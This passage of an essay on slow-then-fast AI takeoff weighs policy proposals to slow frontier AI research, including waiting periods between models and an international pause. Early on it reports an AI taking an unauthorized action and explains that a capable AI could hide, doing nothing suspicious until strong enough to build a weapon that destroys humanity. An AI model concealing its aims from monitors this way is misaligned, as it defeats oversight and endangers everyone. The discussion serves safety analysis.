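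Some lessons from these incidents should still apply in the fast phase, because any capable AI needs secure test environments and people monitoring it. But OpenAI disclosed another unauthorized action in September, after it had strengthened its controls, so fixing the known weaknesses was not enough even for AI that people could still investigate afterwards.

A quiet period after a fix is harder to interpret. Suppose a safe AI causes no incidents, while an unsafe one has a 90% chance of causing a visible incident within six months. If six months pass without an incident, the odds that the AI is safe improve tenfold. But if an unsafe AI could hide well enough to have just a 10% chance of causing a visible incident, the same quiet period would improve the odds by only about 11%.

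Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, its best strategy is to do nothing suspicious for a year. Clumsy early systems could therefore cause many small accidents while capable later ones cause none, which would look like progress in safety.

Years of useful AI could also make people careless. Few people check a calculator's arithmetic, because it is almost never wrong, so they probably wouldn't notice if it began to make small mistakes. A company might argue that its next model will be safe because each previous one was and the next is only a little better. This argument is reasonable while progress is smooth, but it fails when progress switches from slow to fast, because the next model could then be much better than the last.

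People have sometimes been more careful when a danger had a clear threshold. Before the first nuclear test, for example, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Gradual dangers have no obvious moment to stop and check. A slow-then-fast takeoff could have one when people hand AI the last research tasks, if they recognize it in time.

### Could people make the slow phase longer?

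In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the whole field deliberately, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

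Amodei went further on November 30. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security by then. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued, and dozens of engineers moved from improving AI's abilities to security, monitoring and similar work.

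Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay slows only Anthropic, and Google had released four new Gemini models since mid-October.

Amodei's proposal for a waiting period deals more directly with the switch. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained leading model work on future models, except for safety research. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, with an optional extension. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. In Ord's terms, it would set a minimum generation time.

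The software in the expanded example doubles 14 times in a week. The table below shows the minimum time those doublings would take if there were a delay before each new model could help build the next one.

| Waiting period | One doubling per model | Seven doublings per model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 28 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 2.3 years | 4 months |
| 90 days | 3.5 years | 6 months |

Even the shortest wait would make the fast phase much longer. But the rule would work best if it also limited how much each model could improve on the last. It would need to cover improvements made without training a new model too, such as better software around an existing one.

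A few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Amodei's rule would instead limit the pace of the fast phase. OpenAI's limits would require a reliable way to measure intelligence far above the human level, and nobody has one.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. It would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,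 complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose such an agreement in their plan, "AI 2040". As Lawfare describes it, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither felt it had to race. That may be difficult. In September, China was calling the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

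### The case against slowing down

ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown is less likely to give China the lead than many people think. If American laboratories held back each new model for another six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might stay about the same. But holding back releases wouldn't slow progress inside the laboratories, and it could hide the switch from slow to fast takeoff from everyone outside.

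Restrictions on chips or automated research would slow progress itself and reduce the lead somewhat. Suppose a laboratory's computing power grows fourfold and its software becomes three times as efficient each year. Giving up half its chips would set it back by a little over three months, or about half the lead ChinaTalk estimates. The delay could be longer, because the laboratory would also have fewer chips for software research.

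Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends on trusting the regulator. He also argues that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. These are good reasons to design the rules carefully, but they don't show that a fast phase would be safe without rules.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a different case for moving quickly. Its two authors were trying to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning, which they did not fully accept. They argue that a pause could make later progress more abrupt by building up an overhang, and that agreement is easier while only a few companies lead the field. They also argue that time is more valuable during a takeoff than before it, because researchers can then test very powerful systems.

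One reader guessed that a six-month pause would mean about three fewer months later on. Another thought that a month during a takeoff was worth ten times as much for safety research as a month beforehand. On those guesses, the pause would gain six months and lose the equivalent of 30 months of pre-takeoff research.

In a slow-then-fast takeoff, the best time to slow down would be just before the switch to fast progress, when the available AI is most like what will follow. This is an argument against an early pause. But if AI already leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, that period may have begun, and the same reasoning favors slowing down now.

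Another reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. That is a serious problem for the plan to hurry through the slow phase. Hurrying might mean that fewer chips were available when AI took over the research, so the fast phase might start more gently. But if each improvement still made the next one come sooner, progress would keep accelerating, and people would have had less time to prepare.
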